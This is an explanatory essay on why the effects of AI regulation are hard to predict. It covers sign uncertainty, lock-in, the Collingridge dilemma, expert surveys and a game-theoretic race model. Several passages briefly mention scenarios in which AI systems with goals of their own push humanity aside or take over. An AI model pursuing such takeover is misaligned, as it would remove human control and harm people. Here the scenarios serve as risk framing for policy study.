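# Why the effects of AI policy are hard to judge in advance, and the risk of fixing how AI is developed

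## The argument for caution and the terms it uses

AI governance is the study and practice of steering artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, norms and institutions. Some people in the field urge caution about its most far-reaching proposals. They argue that nobody can tell in advance whether some of these proposals would make the world safer or more dangerous, and that a mistaken law may be hard to reverse.

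A law could allow only licensed companies to train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. More recently, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) described a bill in the US Congress that would in effect require a government permit for work on "advanced" AI.

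One reader of such a law expects it to prevent a disaster. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, costs so much that the companies attempting it are few enough for inspectors to monitor. The government can refuse a licence to a careless developer. Licensing also gives researchers more time to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend.

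Another reader expects the same law to bring on a disaster. In this reader's view, developers in countries with lower safety standards would carry on and take the lead. At home, the licence would protect the largest firms from smaller rivals, a complaint that Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* (2023) discusses. AI systems that might have prevented a pandemic or a nuclear war would also arrive later or never, a possibility that *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) raises against strict early regulation.

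These readers may agree entirely about how dangerous AI is but differ over what companies, researchers and rival governments will do once the law is in force, which they can't learn from the text of the bill. Muehlhauser described nearly the same problem in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* in the winter of 2020–21, when he was choosing AI governance projects for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He wrote that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by favouring development in less careful and less cooperative states. He was just as unsure about speeding AI up, which might bring growth and calmer politics or might leave too little time to work out safeguards.

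### Bold interventions and disclosure duties

A *bold intervention* is a rule that determines at least one of three things: who may develop AI, for what purposes, or by what methods. It must also bind strongly or for a long time. The licence determines who may develop AI. A ban on building AI systems that design their own successors would determine the purposes, and a cap on the computing power used to train a model would determine the methods. A guideline that companies may ignore is not a bold intervention, and an emergency order that lapses after ninety days is one only if it is very strict while in force.

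A disclosure duty leaves all three matters open. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a bill summarised in July by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments, and to tell the government about critical safety incidents. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, but a company that reports honestly has met the duty, whatever it has chosen to build. Winter and Bullock estimate the burden of an earlier federal reporting rule, proposed under President Biden and later abandoned, at about five companies each sending one email every few months.

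A reporting duty becomes a licensing requirement if the regulator can delay a model's release until it approves of what the report contains.

### The argument in four premises

Winter and Bullock give a full recent statement of the case for holding back. The four assumptions that they number in their introduction support a wider strategy: avoid overregulating now, and meanwhile build up the government's capacity to regulate. The narrower argument for being slow with bold interventions, laid out in order, runs:

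1. For many bold interventions in AI, we do not know whether the overall effect would be good or bad.
2. Bold interventions tend to be hard to undo.
3. We will know more later about which way their effects run.
4. Waiting costs less than a lasting mistake.

Therefore governments should be slow to adopt bold interventions in AI.

The conclusion depends on every one of the premises. If we knew that a licence would help, we would have no mistake to fear. If a legislature could easily repeal the licence, it could try it and see whether it worked. If we were going to learn nothing in the next five years, waiting would only delay a decision we would have to make with the same information. And if catastrophe were likely in the meantime, even a badly informed law might be better than waiting.

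The second premise holds for some rules much more than for others. Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory regimes are harder to change than one might expect, and path-dependent, meaning that early choices affect which later ones are easy to make. Recent AI policy has examples both for and against this generalisation. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare how major AI frameworks can change. They expect the European Union's AI Act to be difficult to amend, although it includes procedures for updating some of its provisions. By contrast, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. The argument therefore applies more strongly to a statute backed by a new agency than to an order that the next president can revoke.

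Governments will not learn more just by waiting. Someone has to gather the information, which is one reason Winter and Bullock want disclosure and reporting duties now. They also warn that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, and that a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late. In their version of the argument, governments should start preparing for bold rules early, even if they are slow to adopt them.

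The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is also the hardest to check. It compares the harm that happens while a government waits with the harm a lasting rule would do if it were bad, discounted by the chance that the rule is good. Nobody has measured either harm. Waiting has what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, but that value disappears if the government can no longer make the choice later.

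Advocates of caution often add that we have a better idea of the direction of a measure's effects in climate and pandemic policy than in AI policy. The four premises do not depend on this comparison, which is meant to answer the objection that an argument like this would also have blocked action on carbon emissions or infectious disease.

The legal scholar Edward Parson offers some support for this comparison. His *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that societies manage a risk more easily when they understand its causal mechanism, even if the technology is new. Scientists have known the basic mechanism of greenhouse warming for more than a century. Parson lists AI among technologies so diffuse and hard to define that controls may hit the wrong targets, or developers may evade them with small technical changes. However,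 he wrote before today's general-purpose models existed, and understanding how a harm arises helps a legislator but does not guarantee that a particular law will reduce it. Kolt and colleagues also group AI with public health and the climate as domains of complex systems, where small changes can have large, unforeseen effects. This suggests that the fields differ less than the comparison requires.

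### Sign uncertainty, deep uncertainty and lock-in

*Sign uncertainty* means not knowing whether a policy's overall effect is good or bad, as opposed to not knowing how large it is. The name refers to the plus or minus sign in front of a number. Informed people fear that the AI licence will cause deaths. A health ministry that stockpiles a proven antidote has little reason for that fear, though it may have no idea how many lives the stockpile will save.

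Muehlhauser uses a calculation to show funders how much the risk of harm can reduce a grant's value. If a grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. If half of that 60% is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.3 × 100 = 10 units, a quarter as much for the same cost.

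Ten is still more than zero, so someone who had to make a final choice today should still take the ten. Sign uncertainty weakens the case for a policy, but it is not by itself a reason to wait. The argument for waiting also depends on the claims that the harm would last and that better information is coming.

*Deep uncertainty* goes further than ordinary risk, where probabilities can be estimated. An insurer does not know who will die this year, but it can use mortality tables to estimate how many people will. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the US research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, how probable different outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. The long-run effect of AI systems that automate AI research is an example, since people disagree about the mechanism,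 the probabilities and whether the result would be welcome.

Deep uncertainty and sign uncertainty often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Experts might argue endlessly over the probability of an accident even though a certain safety valve helps in every one of their models. They would then know that the valve helps, but not by how much. A doctor faces sign uncertainty without deep uncertainty when excellent statistics show that a treatment cures half of patients and injures the other half, but the doctor can't tell which it will do to a particular patient.

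*Lock-in* is a state in which changing course has become very difficult or impossible, no matter who wants the change. Railway gauge is the textbook case. Once a country has laid its track and built its trains to one width, a government that wants another must replace nearly everything. A law that a new majority could easily repeal next month is not locked in, however old it is. It has lasted because people want it or have not bothered to repeal it.

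### The Collingridge dilemma

People recognized the problem of timing long before modern AI. David Collingridge, who worked at the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston in England, gave it its best-known form in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that society can still steer a technology while it is young, but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. In a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

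Parson explains why a technology becomes harder to control as its effects become better known. Many of the effects appear only after firms have built the technology into products and people have arranged their work and habits around it. By then, it also has defenders who would lose money if it changed.

Both camps in the AI debate can appeal to this problem. Those who want to wait will stress that legislatures do not yet understand what they would be regulating, while those who want to act now will stress that by the time legislatures do understand AI, it will be too entrenched for that knowledge to help. Kolt and colleagues lean towards early action. They think the case for robust intervention in a complex system may weaken with time, and they compare AI with an epidemic, in which lockdowns and border closures work best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it.

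The argument for caution applies Collingridge's point about technologies to laws. A licensing regime is easy to redesign while it is a draft, but hard once it has an agency, a body of case law and a group of licence-holders. A government therefore risks entrenching a bad rule if it acts early or a bad technology if it waits. Determining which would be harder to reverse requires evidence that the dilemma itself does not provide.

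Collingridge thought control was still possible. As Genus and Stirling explain, he advised keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions whose errors come to light quickly and cost little to repair. He called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost", and where nobody could estimate that cost he preferred options with low fixed costs. His cautionary examples included nuclear power, system-built high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, which had long lead times, large units and heavy capital spending. A permanent licensing law would fit his advice poorly, but so would an AI industry that has sunk enormous sums into specialised data centres. His advice is therefore also a problem for anyone who would simply leave the industry alone.

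The record since 1980 is better than the starkest reading of the dilemma would predict. Parson finds that industrial democracies brought many technological risks under control, usually after a delay. They put millions of dirty cars on the road, for example, before they began to clean them up. But he counts catching up late as success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. Car exhaust mostly met that condition. People who fear that AI will not meet it have a serious reason to reject the fourth premise.

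### Two arguments that resemble it

The argument for caution is compatible with believing that AI is dangerous. Some opponents of regulation believe it is not, but that view fits poorly with the argument, because if AI could do little harm or good, a mistaken AI law would matter little too. Holden Karnofsky, for example, ranks AI systems with goals of their own, which push humanity aside, as the worst of the futures he considers. Yet in *How to make the best of the most important century?* he says that many of the things people could do now, including advocating for more caution and safeguards in AI development, might make matters better or worse, and that it is hard to say which. Winter and Bullock likewise start from a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

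The argument also does not imply that regulation is always bad. Winter and Bullock reject that view, noting that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons freely, and they expect that a technology of comparable military importance will need some government oversight. They favour audits, disclosure and protection for whistleblowers, and want governments to spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate. They also rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This assumption is separate from the four premises, so a reader who thinks AI will be the exception can drop it and keep all four.

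The premises can also count against deregulation. A law that barred every government in a country from restricting AI for twenty years would fix who may develop it and how, by letting anyone develop it as they please. Someone who opposes a licence only because its effects are unknown and hard to reverse should be uneasy about that law too.

Lawmakers are choosing among such measures now. Members of both chambers of the US Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). By early December, the proposals included licensing, powers to block a model's release and limits on the pace of development (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Others would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).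 A bill that the Office of Rep. Whitesides has promoted would have the government monitor AI that improves itself.

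## When experts disagree on whether a policy helps or harms

The first premise of the argument for caution is that we do not know whether many bold interventions in AI would do more good than harm. One way to test this is to ask the people who have thought about it longest. The premise would have some support if they disagreed about whether a particular law would help or harm, but it would be weak for that law if nearly all of them expected it to help, even if outsiders found the question baffling.

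### Caution and competition

In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Karnofsky offers an explanation for why well-informed people want opposite things. He describes two ways of thinking about the arrival of AI that could automate scientific and technological progress. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that someone builds it too fast or too carelessly. In the "competition" frame, the most important question is who builds it first, because that government or company could then make many of the decisions that shape what happens afterwards.

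Karnofsky ranks possible futures under the caution frame. The worst is one in which AI systems push humanity aside. The second worst is one in which people control their AI systems, but rival countries use them to expand as fast as they can, and perhaps go to war. It would be better if countries negotiated limits beforehand, and best if they coordinated well enough to put off every irreversible step while people worked out what they wanted. Someone who accepts this ranking wants AI developers to have time, so they might discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI research, or try to build trust between the major powers.

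Someone in the competition frame wants the right people to be ahead. They might call for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or help a company move faster because its leaders seem wise. The two readers who disagreed about the licensing law roughly fit these frames. One welcomes a delay as time for safety research, and the other fears that less careful rivals will use it to catch up.

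Some policies fit both frames. Karnofsky points out that a cautious person might want one country to move fast now, so that it gains a lead long enough to slow down safely later. He takes both frames seriously but fears that people will overrate competition. He thinks it is easier to get excited about helping the good guys win, and that speeding up a favoured company or country tends to pay well.

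Whether a policy helps or harms depends a great deal on how hard the alignment problem is. If it is very hard, whoever rushes will probably lose control of what they build, whichever country they belong to. If it is easy, the finished system will do what its owner wants, so it matters very much who owns it.

Specialists disagree widely about how much risk AI poses. Karnofsky cites an informal survey that was sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5%, some put it above 95%, and others gave answers throughout the range between. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the post that reported the answers, was puzzled that the estimates were so much higher than in similar surveys, and wondered whether people with high estimates were overrepresented. That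 would change the average, but it wouldn't explain away the disagreement among the people who responded.

### How a policy changes sign

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this disagreement carries over to policy. Suppose that a law slowing the leading laboratories is worth +8 if alignment is hard, because researchers make good use of the extra time. If alignment is easy, the law is worth −6, because less careful rivals take the lead and nobody needed the time. Let *p* be the probability that alignment is hard. The expected value of the law is

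8*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 6.

This is zero when *p* = 6/14 = 3/7, or about 43%. People should favour the law if they put the probability above that and oppose it if they put it below. The example can also include a disclosure rule that is worth +1 whether alignment is hard or easy.

| Probability that alignment is hard | Value of slowing the laboratories | Value of the disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
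| 10% | −4.6 | +1 |
| 30% | −1.8 | +1 |
| 43% | 0 | +1 |
| 50% | +1 | +1 |
| 70% | +3.8 | +1 |
| 90% | +6.6 | +1 |

Two people at opposite ends of the table can agree about the disclosure rule without settling anything else, but they can't agree about slowing the laboratories. Between 43% and 50%, slowing the laboratories does some good on average, but less than disclosure, so a legislature with time for only one bill should choose disclosure.

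The 43% threshold is well within the range of opinion that Karnofsky reports, although his figures do not measure quite the same thing as *p*. His respondents estimated the chance of a very bad outcome. Someone who thinks alignment is hard might still expect researchers to solve it in time, and their *p* would then be higher than their estimate of a very bad outcome.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a law gains *G* when alignment is hard and loses *L* when it is easy, it helps on balance only when *p*, the probability that alignment is hard, exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). Someone who believes that slowing down could save humanity from extinction might raise *G* from 8 to 30, which lowers the threshold to 6/36, or about 17%. Someone who doubts that companies would spend the extra time on safety might lower *G* to 2, which raises the threshold to 6/8, or 75%. These two people could both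 put the probability that alignment is hard at 50% and still disagree about whether the law would help.

### Open Philanthropy's search for safe bets

This was a practical problem for Muehlhauser, who had money to give away. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he explained that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants in AI governance. Few people shared its longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should count heavily in decisions made today. Open Philanthropy could have paid people who did not share this view to pursue the right goals, but it mostly did not know which goals were right.

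Muehlhauser was looking for what he called intermediate goals, which are more concrete than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" but less concrete than a particular project. Tighter regulation of AI companies is an example. After hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field, he reported "very little consensus" on which of these goals were good on balance. The veterans also disagreed on more basic questions, including whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, and whether anyone could reliably align a superhuman system built with roughly today's methods.

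He thought there might be even less consensus than a few years earlier, though he acknowledged that the field now had more veterans and therefore more opinions. Strategic agreement had been harder to reach than in pandemic preparedness, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

His grants therefore went largely to work that looked useful on many views, as the disclosure rule did in the example. They paid for research into which goals were worth pursuing, some lines of alignment research, and scholarships and training. He was willing to fund work without consensus, but he believed that the lack of consensus in this field reflected real ignorance about questions that evidence could not easily settle.

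By April 2023, Muehlhauser was readier to name policies. His *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (2023) listed measures that he guessed would reduce existential risk on balance, including licences to develop frontier models and licences to assemble large clusters of advanced chips. He generally thought the United States regulated too much, but he considered such ambitious regulation warranted when half the experts on a technology saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome. He also disclosed that he sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, without shares or pay.

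He still thought any of the twelve might turn out to do more harm than good, either on further analysis or once the government implemented it, and he noted that many experts opposed each one. In a response that a reader copied beneath the list, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that compulsory security features on chips would drive a lot of computing underground, and complained that nobody had ever modelled the fears behind the proposals.

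In a footnote, Muehlhauser wrote that a year earlier he had weakly favoured US subsidies for chip factories and AI research. He now weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, and he added that more analysis could change his mind back. If a full-time specialist could reverse his view within a year, a legislator has reason to be unsure too. But Muehlhauser did decide that he knew enough to support licences, if only tentatively, so his doubts in 2021 should not be read as a permanent objection to every bold rule.

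### What the surveys asked

Muehlhauser was reporting an impression from his own conversations. Open Philanthropy commissioned a more systematic study, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023). In October and November 2022, researchers at the think tank wrote to 229 people they believed were knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, and 107 replied. The researchers asked how each person would feel about funding for 53 intermediate goals. They also asked for estimates of when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe, and for a "theory of victory", a broad plan by which humanity might get through that arrival with good and lasting results.

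The public write-up does not include results for individual goals, so readers cannot tell from it which goals divided the respondents or how many people thought a given goal was harmful. MichaelA and MaxRa, the two researchers who posted it, kept a summary of the results in a separate folder. Readers at first had to request access. In July 2023 MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link, but kept a policy on what readers could share from it.

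The respondents also answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made AI a subject of everyday politics. A co-author at Rethink Priorities later warned that this and other events had opened new opportunities for policy, and that readers might notice some odd omissions from the survey's list of goals.

Surveys from the next two years show much more agreement. For *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what those companies should do. On average, 85.2% of the 51 who replied agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. A majority supported 49 of the 50. Almost all (98%) wanted companies to assess a powerful model's risks before releasing it, test it for dangerous capabilities, and commission outside audits. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser are both listed as participants.

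The following year, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed 76 of the 303 specialists they had approached for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). They asked whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors such as power or digital infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, harmful discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Depending on the risk, between 70% and 91% agreed that incident reporting and the sharing of security information would reduce it, and between 62% and 87% agreed that independent audits before release would. Under another measure, which comes close to a bold intervention, an outside body such as a regulator would set a limit on a model's risk or capabilities, and a company whose model crossed it would have to halt development and deployment at once. Between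 51% and 78% thought that this would reduce the risk.

The experts may not have resolved their differences. Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Critics of a bold law often doubt these assumptions. Participants also judged whether a measure would reduce a particular risk, which is a narrower question than whether it would do more good than harm. A participant could have agreed that a mandatory halt would make a biological attack less likely, while also believing that it would let a worse developer take the lead.

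The selection of measures and respondents probably also raised agreement. For their list, Uuk and colleagues looked for practices that experts had already recommended and some companies already followed. People from industry made up 17.2% of those they approached but only 7.9% of those who answered. As a result, few respondents would have had to carry out the measures.

Schuett and colleagues asked mostly about how any company should conduct itself, whatever it is building. Agreement was weaker towards the bottom of their list, where several statements concerned the pace of development or a company's dealings with governments and rivals. Registering large training runs with a government ranked 43rd by average agreement, and notifying a government before releasing a model ranked 46th. The proposal that companies should not release models much more capable than any existing one ranked 49th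 and drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%. Notifying other laboratories before a release ranked last. Even these statements had more support than opposition on average.

One statement near the top that seems bold, ranked 16th by the experts, is that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Two people can both agree with it even if one thinks current models are already dangerous enough and the other thinks no model will be for decades. The statement also describes what a responsible company should do, and a person may want companies to restrain themselves without wanting a government to force them to.

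### Practices and strategy

Perhaps, then, experts agree about company practices and disagree about strategy. This would fit the argument Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues make in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, that the policy objectives a person should work towards depend greatly on their larger idea of how the world can get through the arrival of powerful AI. An outside audit is compatible with most such ideas, but a cap on the pace of development fits only some.

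Another possible explanation is that opinion converged as the technology became easier to see. Muehlhauser described the lack of consensus in 2021 and Rethink Priorities ran its survey in 2022, while the surveys that found agreement came after ChatGPT's release. Asking the same people both sorts of question after 2022 would help separate the two explanations.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, came close to doing so. In mid-2024 they surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and others using a Policy Delphi, a method with several rounds of questions meant to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them. The panel agreed strongly about administration. 84% rated sufficient resources for enforcement as important to keeping the EU's AI Act useful as technology changed, and 80% rejected continued reliance on self-regulation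 by industry.

The panel was less united on bolder proposals. Ojanen and colleagues asked how desirable it would be for governments to severely restrict the development and deployment of ever larger models for safety reasons. About 48% called this desirable, 24% undesirable, and the rest were neutral. When asked whether the EU should proactively regulate the chips, computing power and infrastructure behind AI, 58% agreed and 21% disagreed, short of the researchers' lowest standard for consensus. Yet 73% of the panel had rated infrastructure and computing power an important stage for regulation to address.

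Only about 20 people answered each question, so the 24% who opposed severe restrictions were five respondents, and the panel had almost nobody from industry. The experts also leaned towards the bold options, by roughly two to one in one case and nearly three to one in the other, which supports the first premise less than an even split would. Still, the practices-and-strategy explanation predicts this pattern, and the survey's date counts against the idea that ChatGPT had ended the disagreement.

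In a larger survey from 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, questioned 350 experts. CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that more than 70% believed a binding international treaty or a serious AI accident would make the governance of AI more coherent. They were divided over public protest, which 44% expected to have the same effect and 35% expected to have very little effect. Governance can be coherent without being good, so these answers do not show whether the experts thought any given treaty would help. Their main worries included regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments that are supposed to oversee them. This is a reason to question whether a licensing agency would stay independent after a few years of dealing with the companies it licenses.

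The public seems to be divided in a similar way. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, a survey of Americans, 86% considered it important to verify that AI systems are trustworthy, even if this slowed innovation, and 87% wanted accountability even if it created legal risks. But when they had to choose, 49% preferred international coordination on the most advanced AI and 41% preferred full US control over its own course.

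People who expect AI to go badly can still be unsure whether a policy would help or harm. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the blog of the research group AI Futures, considers it extremely likely that a race among companies without government oversight would end with AI systems taking over. This would put him near the bottom row of the table in the worked example. Yet he reports "significant sign-uncertainty" about measures that strengthen the United States against China, including export controls on chips. A larger American lead might persuade a reluctant China to negotiate an agreement to slow down, but if both countries were nearly ready to sign one, it might tempt the United States to keep racing.

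Marsh has similar doubts about protecting data centres against foreign spies, because the same security would make it easier to hide a dangerous project. He is comfortable with only a few specific proposals. Congress would set up a committee to investigate advanced AI, and the government would keep a register of where powerful chips are and develop equipment that could limit a data centre to running approved models, in case a future agreement required it. For now, these steps would mostly gather information and prepare for later decisions. His case suggests that answering the alignment question would still leave it unclear whether some policies help or harm, since some of the doubt is about what other governments would do.

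### Whether disagreement shows that nobody can know

Experts can disagree about whether a policy helps or harms even when the answer can be known. Some may have better evidence than others, and some may have a financial interest in one answer. If half the engineers in a room think a bridge will stand and half think it will collapse, one half is right, and may have done the calculation properly.

Experts can also disagree because nobody has done the research. In a 2021 post, Muehlhauser cautioned that he and several others had tried to work out which goals were worth pursuing, without clearly making much progress. A commenter called weeatquince replied that there was very little sign of such attempts. The commenter argued that a serious effort would have produced lists of possible goals, scenario exercises and comparisons of strategies, and added that people at several research centres had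 said this research was not happening. The Rethink Priorities survey supplied a list of goals a year later. If the objection is right, experts disagreed in 2021 partly because the question had been neglected, and more research could have reduced the disagreement.

Defenders of the premise can grant most of this. Even if someone has the right answer, a legislature needs to be able to identify that person before it votes. We can easily identify good weather forecasters because they make thousands of predictions that we can check. Nobody has a comparable record on the long-run effects of AI laws, and the record of predictions about AI in general is discouraging. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that experts and professional forecasters predict AI less reliably than other subjects. It also quotes the researchers behind a large survey of AI experts, who concluded that their respondents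 were "not accurate forecasters" across the range of questions.

How much experts seem to disagree also depends on who counts as an expert. The person who ran the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* came away thinking that leaders and key thinkers held a wide range of views. But a reader pointed to whole camps outside the survey's social circle, including those around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaign group Pause AI. A legislature that heard testimony from only one of these groups would hear more agreement than exists among experts.

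The reply narrows the premise to what lawmakers can justify believing now, leaving open what people could find out later. The argument for caution depends on this narrower version, because its third premise is that we will know more later.

Like Muehlhauser's risky grant, a law can have a positive expected value even when experts disagree on whether it would help or harm. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that half of a senator's advisers put the chance that alignment is hard at 10% and the other half at 90%. A senator who trusts them equally will settle on 50%, at which the law to slow the laboratories is worth +1. Half the advisers will still warn that voting for it would do serious harm, and the other half that voting against it would lose a large benefit.

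## How reactions to a rule can weaken or reverse its effect

Even if the senator's advisers agreed about how hard alignment is, they would still have to predict how people would respond to the law. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a larger version of this problem. It concludes that the effects of very advanced AI on international relations are very hard to predict because uncertainty about the technology interacts with uncertainty about how societies will respond.

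A rule's direct effect is what it would do if everyone else carried on as before. People's responses weaken that effect if they offset part of it, and reverse it if they more than offset it, so that the rule does the opposite of what it was meant to do. A rule can also achieve its aim but have harmful side effects. Critics of regulation often fail to distinguish these outcomes, but only a reversal, or side effects that do more harm than the rule does good, would make a well-meant rule harmful overall.

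### Four responses

A developer who dislikes a rule can move to a country that doesn't have it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each laboratory in a country has a 1% chance of a serious accident every year. A new rule halves this to 0.5%, while laboratories abroad have a 2% chance. If a tenth of the country's laboratories move abroad, the average risk across all the original laboratories is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.65%, so the rule still helps, but less than if they had all stayed. If a third leave, the average is back at 1%. If half leave, it is 1.25%, so the rule has increased the risk.

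Legislators can make moving abroad less attractive by tying a rule to where a firm's customers are instead of where the firm is. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any firm that processes the personal data of EU residents, wherever the firm has its headquarters (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*). A developer that moves to Singapore must therefore still comply unless it also gives up its European users.

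Rivals can also speed up when a competitor slows down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines the argument that a country pausing for safety checks makes itself vulnerable, because the side with the best technology can deter everyone else. The idea has a long history in the study of war. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski held that a large imbalance of power prevents conflict, since the stronger side has no need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to.

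If one country slows its AI development, a rival that was hurrying only because it feared losing might slow down too. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. They took account of the opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. A country that slows down alone might therefore receive some caution in return, or it might fall behind and become reckless itself. People playing a game are a poor substitute for governments, so the experiment shows that both reactions are plausible but provides little evidence about which is more likely.

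Developers may also use a gain in safety to pursue more speed or power, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation. People take risks more often because each one has become less likely to cause harm, though any harm still falls on the same people. In moral hazard, by contrast, people take more risks because somebody else will bear the harm.

Finally, small firms may leave the market because much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. A lawyer's opinion, for example, costs about the same whether a product has a thousand users or a hundred million. A compliance cost of €100,000 is half the income of a firm that earns €200,000, but a thousandth of the income of one that earns €100 million. A rule written with the largest companies in mind can therefore leave them with fewer competitors. This is also a common objection to licensing AI developers.

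### A race in which safer technology raises the risk

Because of risk compensation, an improvement everybody wants could make everybody less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) works out when this would happen in a race between two states.

In their model, two states each want to be the first to use a powerful new technology successfully. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and has some chance of rising a level at the end of every period. In each period, both states decide at the same time whether to wait or to deploy a version of the technology that is no more powerful than their knowledge allows. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives a state a better chance of winning than deploying a weaker version it understands better, but also a higher risk of causing a disaster that harms both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology,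 so it wins without any risk.

If both states deploy at the same time, the one with the more powerful version gets the first try. If the versions are equally powerful, a coin toss decides who goes first. If the first try has no effect, the other state gets a turn. A disaster is worth −1 to each state. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much each state would hate to see the other win. Enmity is between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

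Stafford and colleagues illustrate the model with charts, and a reader can use the settings of one chart to work out a tied race by hand. Both states are at level 2, with a 25% chance of reaching level 3 after each period, and enmity is 0.3. A try with the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, a 45% chance of winning, and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. A try with the powerful version has a 5% chance of achieving nothing and a chance *d* of causing a disaster.

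Suppose that both states are careful and use the weaker version. The first to try causes a disaster with probability 5%. Half the time nothing happens and the other state takes its turn, which adds 0.5 × 5%, for a total of 7.5% in the period. In a quarter of cases neither try has any result. The race then returns to where it was if neither state moves up to level 3, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. The chance *R* that the race ever ends in disaster is therefore

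*R* = 0.075 + 0.25 × 0.5625 × *R*,

which gives *R* = 8.7%. If there is no disaster, each state loses half the time, so being careful is worth −0.087 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.913 = −0.224 to each of them.

Now suppose one state considers switching to the powerful version while the other stays careful. It would go first and would nearly always either win or cause a disaster, so switching is worth about −*d* − 0.014. The small second term covers the cases in which its attempt fails and the other state gets a turn. Switching is the better choice if this value is above −0.224, which means *d* is below 21%. In that case, both states end up using the powerful version. If *d* is above 21%, both can stay careful because neither has a reason to switch.

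The table gives the chance that the race ends in disaster, with a second column for more hostile rivals (enmity 0.6). By the same calculation, those rivals give up on caution once *d* falls below about 34%.

| Chance that one use of the powerful version causes a disaster | Risk over the whole race, enmity 0.3 | Risk over the whole race, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 31.5% |
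| 22% | 8.7% | 23.1% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 15% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 8% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Suppose engineers reduce the danger of the powerful version from 22% to 20%. Between the milder rivals, this raises the total risk from 8.7% to 21.0%, because both states now find the powerful version worth using. The engineers would have to cut the danger to about 8% to bring the total risk below where it started. Between the bitter rivals, who were already using the powerful version, the same work lowers the total risk from 23.1% to 21.0%. Two advisers who agree about the engineering could therefore disagree about whether a safety improvement helps or harms if they differ on how hostile the rivals are.

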